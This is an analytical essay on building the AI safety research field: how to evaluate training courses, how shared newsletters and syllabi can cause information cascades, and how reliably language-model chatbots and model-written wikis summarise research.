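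*How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people who succeeded, and warns readers about survivorship bias. Such interviews leave out people who read the same books and posts and then gave up or decided that the arguments were wrong. Without them, nobody can tell whether a text helps people become researchers or whether most interested people just happen to come across it.

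### What BlueDot's graduates did next

BlueDot Impact has published much better data on careers. For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, it checked the applications of all 342 people it had accepted in 2022 and judged that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed the alumni, searched their LinkedIn profiles and websites, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full time, an increase of 105.

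Of the 105 participants who entered the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans, so BlueDot did not credit the course with their entry. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared those 20 people's plans with their later actions and survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. Its final count nevertheless credits the course with all 20.

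The course cost roughly £150,000, or about £440 per student. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20. The second figure is fairer, although it leaves out any benefit to the other 85, who BlueDot believes found work sooner because of the course.

Even a perfect count of jobs would not show how much people had learned. *Simon Lermen's Shortform* quotes Oliver Habryka's remark that half of the people finishing MATS, a research mentoring programme, could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Lermen, who took part in MATS twice, thinks this is "sadly somewhat true", but acknowledges that participants' coding scores and mentors' feedback have improved. These are impressions of a different programme, but they are a reason to test understanding separately from employment.

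### What a fair comparison would need

People who want to work on AI safety are more likely to apply for a course on it and more likely to work on it later. This self-selection can make a useless course look effective. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, wrote in *How educational courses help build fields* (2024) that people enrol because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual".

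People whom a course turns down were interested as well, so they can serve as a comparison group. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, suggests comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. She audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison group. She also criticised BlueDot's more recent claim that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, because BlueDot did not define such roles or explain how it had counted them. BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 course was much clearer on both points.

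A fair study would compare graduates with applicants from the same round who had similar scores but did not take the course. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as success, and search equally hard for information about both groups. If they surveyed only graduates, they would probably find more graduates in relevant jobs. Ideally, the person classifying the jobs would not know who had taken the course.

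The groups would also have to be large. BlueDot credits the course with bringing 20 people into the field, about 6% of those it accepted. Suppose 30% of similar applicants would have entered the field anyway and the course raised this to 36%. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test. BlueDot turned down only 108 applicants in 2022, so one round would be far too small. It has since taught more than 10,000 people, and could combine many rounds or pool its data with other programmes, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

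Her method would measure the effect on borderline applicants. Someone from ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants, whom this comparison would leave out. Thomas-Walters gave a reasonable answer to a similar objection, saying that the strongest applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help.

Comparing people BlueDot accepted with those it rejected would mostly measure the value of the discussion groups, contacts and deadlines, because rejected applicants can still read the curriculum online. A randomised trial would be a better test of the summaries themselves. Shah's script could already produce two versions of an issue, so he could have sent a random half of his subscribers a summary of a paper and the other half only a link to it, then asked everyone a few questions about the paper a month later.

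### How repeated agreement can mislead

If many people learn from the same summary, they may make the same mistakes. In an information cascade, people then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Suppose five researchers consider a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and each is right 70% of the time. If one endorses the claim, the odds that it is true go from 1 : 1 to 7 : 3. If they judge it independently, each further endorsement multiplies the odds by 7 : 3 again. But if some of them merely repeat a newsletter whose writer is also right 70% of the time, their endorsements together multiply the odds by 7 : 3 only once.

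| How the five came to agree | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five judged it independently | 16,807 : 243 | 98.6% |
| Four repeated the newsletter and one checked | 49 : 9 | 84.5% |
| All five repeated the newsletter | 7 : 3 | 70% |

An observer who mistakes the last case for the first will think the chance of error is 1.4% when it is 30%. One independent check is therefore very useful. If the fifth researcher had checked the claim and disagreed, the odds would have gone back to 1:1.

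A cascade can also hide that disagreement. Imagine a researcher who reads the paper and concludes that the claim is false, but has heard two colleagues endorse it. If she assumes that they judged it independently, she puts the odds that it is true at (7 : 3) × (7 : 3) × (3 : 7) = 7 : 3. She decides that the claim is probably true and endorses it too, so the next person hears three endorsements. But if both colleagues took the claim from the newsletter, their endorsements should count only once, and she should be undecided.

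### Why Shah thought the risk was small

Shah knew that nearly everyone in the field was reading his newsletter, and cascades were the only kind of harm he considered important enough to discuss in his first retrospective. He was not very worried about them, because the newsletter contained so much that he doubted any single idea could spread widely through it. Some readers would always forget it. The only possible exceptions were big ideas that he repeated often. His best example was his general opposition to how Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought about AI safety, but their approach was still common among researchers. He also thought that established researchers would not adopt a whole outlook just because others held it, though they might give others' views too much weight.

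One reader added that Shah labelled his opinions as his own, which should discourage uncritical agreement. Shah replied that journalists' readers often agree uncritically too. He thought the labels helped a good deal but was not confident they were enough. In another exchange that year, he accepted that, among safety researchers, the newsletter strongly amplified whatever it covered.

Shah's example is reassuring about ideas that researchers already knew well. Many had met Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments before they saw the newsletter, and could compare Shah's account with other sources. They would have been less able to do that with a technical paper they knew only from his summary. His argument also doesn't cover omissions, because readers who can forget an idea he repeated still can't notice that he left another one out.

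### Does a common syllabus favour some research?

Courses could make people think more alike than newsletters do, because everyone on a course reads the same things in the same order when they know least about the subject. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* offered only "some of the key research directions", and newcomers had little basis for guessing what he had left out.

One critic listed subjects that seemed to be missing, including the complexity of human values and how badly societies tend to handle new dangers. The critic thought that much of the disagreement about what to do about AI came from differing views on how societies handle such dangers. A participant wanted more arguments against the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that a Stanford group had added some to its version.

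Bernardi thinks some uniformity is a benefit of courses, because it gets everyone "singing from the same hymn sheet". People can discuss and criticise a field more easily once someone has laid out its existing ideas, and Bernardi thinks no curriculum could satisfy everybody. This is a good argument for a common starting point but a weaker one for any particular selection of material, since beginners can't easily criticise what they haven't seen.

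BlueDot's decision to drop agent foundations shows how hard the choice can be. Even the reader who was tempted to build a separate course on conceptual alignment called the decision "quite reasonable". Slow theoretical work is less urgent if powerful AI might arrive soon, and many beginners would spend the week wondering why they were studying it.

### How much do researchers agree?

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the most relevant survey. About 125 alignment researchers rated research directions and predicted how the community would rate them. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory. Their predictions were very accurate.

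A critic of common syllabuses would expect roughly this, since BlueDot Impact's course now has units on evaluations and on understanding AI but no core reading on agent foundations. But the present course dates from a 2025 redesign, so it cannot have produced opinions that researchers held in 2024. BlueDot may have followed the researchers, or both may have responded to the same events. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer these areas because they can make visible progress there quickly. They acknowledge that their company, AE Studio, has an interest in the argument because it works on neglected approaches.

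On other questions, the respondents misjudged one another. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that the community would see work on safety and work on making AI more capable as incompatible. If everyone had absorbed the same opinions, they would probably have guessed these answers correctly. But people who defer to their colleagues while misjudging what those colleagues believe may adopt a view that few of them hold.

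The survey could have made the field look more uniform than it is. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all respondents through LessWrong, and the respondents rated categories taken from an earlier edition of the *Shallow Review*. Anyone whose work did not fit those categories would have had trouble showing that in their answers.

Researchers also influence one another without any newsletter or course. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project based on 17 interviews with experts, set out to find which views are consensus, contested or fringe. It assumed that many opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at laboratories and shared offices. A cascade could easily begin in such a conversation and would be harder to trace than one that started with a dated, signed entry in Shah's spreadsheet.

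### Which remedies help?

Because Shah signed his opinions, readers could see when several people were relying on him. But his summaries were less neutral than the labels implied. He explained in 2021 that he usually left out claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article, so people who skipped his opinion still read a version he had filtered. He often let the original researchers comment before publication, which would have caught misrepresentations but could not correct his choice of papers.

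One reader suggested that two contributors each give an opinion on the same paper. This would help most if the second contributor wrote an opinion before reading the first one's. Shah suggested that readers could also get a second view on which papers to cover by picking out the most interesting papers from someone else's annual review, then looking up his summaries of them. They would also notice if the review included important work that he had not covered.

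Several lenses on one topic preserve different explanations, but LessWrong puts the most popular lens first. More people will see that lens and can like it, so a small early lead could grow even if the lens is no better than the others. LessWrong could reduce this problem by showing new lenses in random order until a reasonable number of people had read each one.

Alternative course weeks have a practical weakness, because a group has to know enough about agent foundations to choose it over governance. Optional readings have even less effect because few students open them. Separate courses can add variety to the field even if each is narrow. Lens Academy, for instance, built its introductory course around a single book. In a reply to *Reflections on Lens Academy*, an organiser admitted that the book was not perfect and said they expected to add other material.

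The reader who considered a course on conceptual alignment thought of an easier way to keep judgements independent. Bernardi had recommended interviewing three to five experts about what to teach. The reader planned to ask them what they would include before showing them a draft, so that they would not just react to someone else's list.

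## How much of the summarising can language models do?

Anyone can now paste an alignment paper into a chatbot and get a summary, instead of waiting for someone like Shah to write one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that biologists already widely use language models to review literature. Biologists now acknowledge using these models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

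Two shared references on AI risk use language models. AISafety.info added a chatbot to its FAQ, and models wrote every page of Longterm Wiki. Both projects can produce text with very little effort, but someone still has to check whether it is right.

### How AISafety.info's chatbot finds an answer

A language model by itself answers from what it learned in training, so it cannot cover later papers or reliably identify the source of a claim. Retrieval-augmented generation works around these limits by using software to search a collection of documents, then having the model write its answer from the passages it finds.

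AISafety.info wanted the chatbot to handle the "long tail" of unusual questions that its human-written answers did not cover. The team set out the steps in AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot*:

1. Programs copy articles from chosen sources and store the text in a database, along with details such as the writer and date.
2. Software cuts each document into chunks of a fixed size.
3. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings should get similar lists.
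4. When someone types a question, the software looks for the chunks closest to it in meaning.
5. It puts those chunks into a prompt, with instructions on how to structure the answer and format the citations.
6. A language model writes the answer and links it to the sources of the chunks.

Engineers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists. Suppose each list has only two numbers. The question is (3, 4), one passage is (4, 3) and another is (4, −3). To get the cosine, the software multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists, which are both 5 here:

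- First passage: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
- Second passage: (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0

The software would pass the first passage to the model and ignore the second. Real lists are far longer, but the calculation is the same. A high score means that a passage is about something similar to the question, but the passage may still be false or fail to answer it.

The chatbot's documents come from the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. Kirchner and colleagues first collected them at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and announced the dataset in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. AISafety.info's volunteers later cut it down and updated it. The public copy has 14,271 documents, including papers, blog posts and text from YouTube videos. It also includes the Alignment Newsletter, Arbital, readings from AGI Safety Fundamentals and AISafety.info's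 own FAQ, so the chatbot depends partly on summaries that people had already written.

Visitors could choose between three levels of difficulty. The software used the same chunks for each level and changed only the instructions to the model, whereas Arbital's volunteers would have had to write three separate pages.

### Where one answer can go wrong

AISafety.info tells visitors that its chatbot will give them a human-written answer when the site has one, but this does not always happen. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a reviewer's notes on about two months of screen recordings, describes a visitor who asked "What is instrumental convergence?" on 25 June 2024. The phrase refers to the idea in Bostrom's chapter that agents with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as resources. The site had a human-written answer, but the visitor got a generated one. The visitor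 had typed the question instead of choosing it from the site's suggestions, and the reviewer proposed that the software match such questions by meaning.

Once the chatbot began to generate an answer, errors could enter at several points. The dataset might not contain the right document. It has plenty of older writing on instrumental convergence, but the chatbot would need recent papers to tell a visitor whether researchers had observed it in the latest models. AISafety.info's team designed the dataset to fetch new articles automatically, but in a 2026 comment on the LessWrong post *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, someone working on its code wrote that the public copy was out of date and that they themselves were the main bottleneck. The chatbot has its own database, which may be more current.

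The search could also find passages that resemble the question but use a word in a different sense. In most of machine learning, for example, "convergence" means that a model's training has settled down. A fixed-size chunk might end just before the sentence that qualifies its main claim. The dataset's compilers warn that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. Because the dataset contains both papers and Shah's summaries of them, an answer could cite a paper and its summary as if they were two independent sources.

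Even with the right passages, the model could make claims that they do not support. Suppose a passage argues that agents with many different goals would have reason to acquire resources, and the model writes that advanced AI will seize resources. The citation would lead to a real and relevant source, so visitors would have to read the passage to notice the error.

Most of them probably did not. The reviewer saw many people leave quickly, and few who read an answer asked another question. But the reviewer found the answers to sincere questions satisfactory, including career advice for a game programmer in Cape Town. Most of the strange replies seemed to come from a single software fault, which often led the model to begin "Based on the sources provided" when it had received no sources. These are one person's impressions, and the notes include no systematic comparison of answers with their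 sources.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in the chatbot than in the FAQ, where an editor can fix an answer once for everyone. Users can paste their question, the generated answer and its citations into a form called *Stampy Chatbot Issues* so that the team can track problems. The team may use these reports to improve the system, but the chatbot generates a new answer each time, so the next visitor who asks the same question may get the same error.

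### A wiki that models write

Longterm Wiki is meant to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where to spend the next dollar or hour on AI safety. According to its *About This Wiki*, it has about 550 pages on subjects such as risks, organisations and people. Claude, Anthropic's model, does most of the writing.

Each page follows a template and a style guide for its type. The wiki keeps some information, including experts' positions and probability estimates, in separate files. An editor can change a figure in one of these files and update every page that uses it.

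An automated process then grades most pages from 0 to 10 on focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability, and combines the grades into a score out of 100. The grading is meant to be harsh, and a 7 already counts as exceptional. Contributors may not set the score by hand, so they can't inflate their own pages' scores, but a page can get a score before any person has read it.

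The wiki also runs more than 20 automatic checks. The ones it describes catch faulty formatting, links to nonexistent pages and scores entered by hand. None of these compares a claim with its source, so a page could pass them all and still be wrong. The wiki's creator has warned readers that a percentage without a citation may well be Claude's guess.

### Testing the wiki on AISafety.info

The wiki's page about AISafety.info is a useful test because the project has left a fairly good public record. Longterm Wiki's *Stampy / AISafety.info*, last edited on 2 February 2026, gets much of the general description right, including how the chatbot works. Several details are wrong or out of date:

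| February 2026 page | Other records |
|---|---|
| Maintenance is "Active", with paid editor fellowships | The second fellowship ended in October 2023, and there is no clear record of a third |
| The dataset has 10,000 to 100,000 documents | The public copy has 14,271 |
| Rob Miles founded the project as a registered charity | Ashgro, a separate charity, receives its donations |
| The chatbot runs on GPT models | It began with GPT-3.5 but was using Claude by summer 2024 |

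The figure for the dataset shows how such a mistake can happen. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, sorts datasets into broad size categories. The wiki gives the category as if it were an estimate, although the exact number is on the same page.

The February page is also inconsistent about the fellowships. Its opening table lists them as evidence of active maintenance, but according to a later section, two rounds were complete and more would depend on funding. By April 2026, the wiki listed the fellowships as paused.

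The April version is more accurate. In its 2023 funding application, AISafety.info described a fellowship then under way and asked for money to run more. A model that relied on this application in 2026 could easily have written that the fellowships were active. The project does not seem to have announced a pause, but the budget in its later appeal for donations was too small for a fellowship on the old scale. Even "paused" may be too hopeful, since it implies the fellowships will resume.

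The automated grader gave the February page 45 out of 100, with 5 out of 10 for rigour, according to Longterm Wiki's data on the page. This was a reasonable warning, especially as the page had no footnotes, but readers cannot tell from a low score which statements to distrust. People who needed the page to learn about the project would probably have missed these errors, which someone who knew the project could have found quickly.

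One page is not enough to judge how often the wiki is wrong. AISafety.info is a small project with scattered records, and the wiki's pages on better-documented subjects may be better.

### How often models overstate research

Machine summaries often leave out the limits that scientists place on their conclusions, and researchers have measured this fault much more carefully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested for it in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles.

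They classed a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category without a number or other limit, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared the summaries with the originals. One original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them, but left out the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index.

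Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had many more:

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the prompts that Peters and Chin-Yee tried, the last three models produced between 26 and 73 more broad conclusions per 100 summaries than the abstracts contained. Asking for accuracy usually made broad conclusions more likely, and nearly doubled their odds overall. Claude's summaries, however, did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Reducing the randomness of a model's output to zero helped, but people often can't change that setting in an ordinary chat window.

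For the full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in how often broad conclusions appeared is smaller than this ratio suggests. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, the odds would have been 2 : 3. Multiplying these by 4.85 gives about 3.2 : 1, or 76%, so broad conclusions would have been not quite twice as common in the models' summaries.

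The study counted changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" as broadening a claim, even though the broader claim may well be correct. In AI research, this change of tense is more serious, because a result about last year's model may not hold for this year's. Gasteiger noted the small models and single training runs in one experiment, but a summary could easily reduce the finding to "stories about bad AI make models misbehave" and leave out the details readers need to judge it.

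### What tests of 2026 models add

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent tests cover broader kinds of work.

Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described a set of 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models averaged 65% when Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to people.

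In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best average to 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra only matched October's leaders at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November results met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. This matters a great deal for summaries, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lead with a minor result. The models also rated their own output above better work by people. An automated grader with the same bias would score model-written pages too highly.

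Two other tests measured how well models find and combine information. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis built 200 tasks with experts from 83 occupations. Each task would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that the best model, Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements, after weighting. Many of the tasks involved drawings, maps or spreadsheets, so the score probably understates how well the model would summarise an ordinary paper.

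The other test required models to find the right figures in spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its accuracy on a single attempt was therefore at least 62.5%, and could have been as high as about 91% if every question was equally hard (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). Even at 91%, people who asked the same question on different days would sometimes get different answers.

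Newer models seem to make fewer crude mistakes. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, describes trying the model on a range of difficult projects and concludes that its weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is a judgement from experience rather than a count, but it is consistent with Epoch's results. The mistakes that remain, such as poor emphasis, are harder for a newcomer to notice than an invented paper.

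### Does anyone still need a shared summary?

Summaries generated on demand solve some problems that earlier projects couldn't. On Arbital, some readers got stuck on converting odds into a probability, a step that a chatbot could explain immediately. People have also used AISafety.info's chatbot in Spanish and Chinese, and were apparently satisfied with it. If only a few specialists care about a new paper, a generated summary may be the only one it ever gets.

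A generated summary is also good enough for many of the decisions that Shah's early entries supported. Someone deciding whether to read a paper can ask a model for its question, method and main result. If the summary exaggerates, they will probably find out if they read the paper. The greater danger is that a dull or mistaken summary leads them to skip a paper they needed.

The case for a shared text is strongest when many people need the same explanation. About 450 people opened a typical issue of the Alignment Newsletter in 2019. If each had generated a private summary of one paper and spent ten minutes checking it, they would have spent 75 hours in total. With a shared summary, one person could have spent an hour checking it thoroughly and saved the others the work. Models reduce the effort of explaining, but with private summaries every reader has to repeat the same checking, which is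 a new form of what Olah and Carter call research debt.

Readers can also correct a public text together. In 2023, readers who found AISafety.info's opening confusing complained where the team could see it, and the team later rewrote the introduction. A private conversation with a chatbot usually leaves nothing for the next reader to improve. A discussion group also can't easily argue about a passage that only one member has seen, and a researcher can't easily cite a definition from a private chat.

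Private summaries may not make people's opinions more independent either. If five colleagues ask the same model about a paper and it makes the same mistake each time, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion. They might never realise that they shared a source if the answers were worded differently, whereas newsletter readers could at least discover that they had all read the same entry by Shah.

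AISafety.info's original division of labour still makes sense. People write and check answers to the questions that thousands of visitors ask, and a language model answers the rest. This works only if the software recognises a common question when someone types it, which it failed to do for instrumental convergence.

### Which costs fall and which remain

Drafting has become much cheaper. Longterm Wiki's creator estimates that adding a basic page costs about $3 to $6, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. AISafety.info's grants came to about $360 for each answer it had online in 2023. Those grants also paid for work on older answers, but that explains only part of such a large difference.

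Updating is also getting easier. A model can rewrite a page whenever its sources change, and Longterm Wiki's shared files reduce the number of places where someone has to correct a fact. But a person still has to keep the system running. The Alignment Research Dataset was supposed to update itself, but its public copy fell behind, and the person working on its code admitted they had been hesitant to update it.

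Models can do much of the work of selecting papers, though their choices depend heavily on which papers they start with. For *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a newcomer began with about 350 papers that Claude had found, then collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers, with summaries and tags that help people find a dataset or a technique.

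This is far more than Shah could have read, but the method favours papers that cite the original 350 and leaves out most blog posts. Readers soon noticed that the database contained nothing from Distill, the journal that published *Research Debt*. The database's creator also thought that most of the papers were not substantive, and advised people not to put much weight on Claude's scores for novelty and usefulness. A researcher with limited time still needs someone to pick out the few papers that matter.

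Checking is now the largest cost. Generating basic versions of all 550 pages on Longterm Wiki would cost between $1,650 and $3,300. Spending two hours checking each page would cost $16,500 in total, at the roughly $15 an hour that AISafety.info paid its fellows. Specialists would charge more, and a page would need checking again whenever a model rewrote it. Models can help by finding the passage behind each claim, so a person only has to compare the two, but someone still has to decide whether the page has left out anything important.

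Wikipedia has dealt with the problem by telling editors not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline took effect in November 2025, and its stated reason is that models are not good at this (quoted in Willison, 2025). That reason has become weaker as models have improved, but readers still need to know who is responsible for mistakes.

AISafety.info's 2023 rule that writers must label a model's draft and take responsibility for it has held up better. Longterm Wiki could do something similar by showing, beside each page's score, who last checked the page against its sources and when. Readers of its page about AISafety.info would then have known whether anyone had looked into the fellowships.
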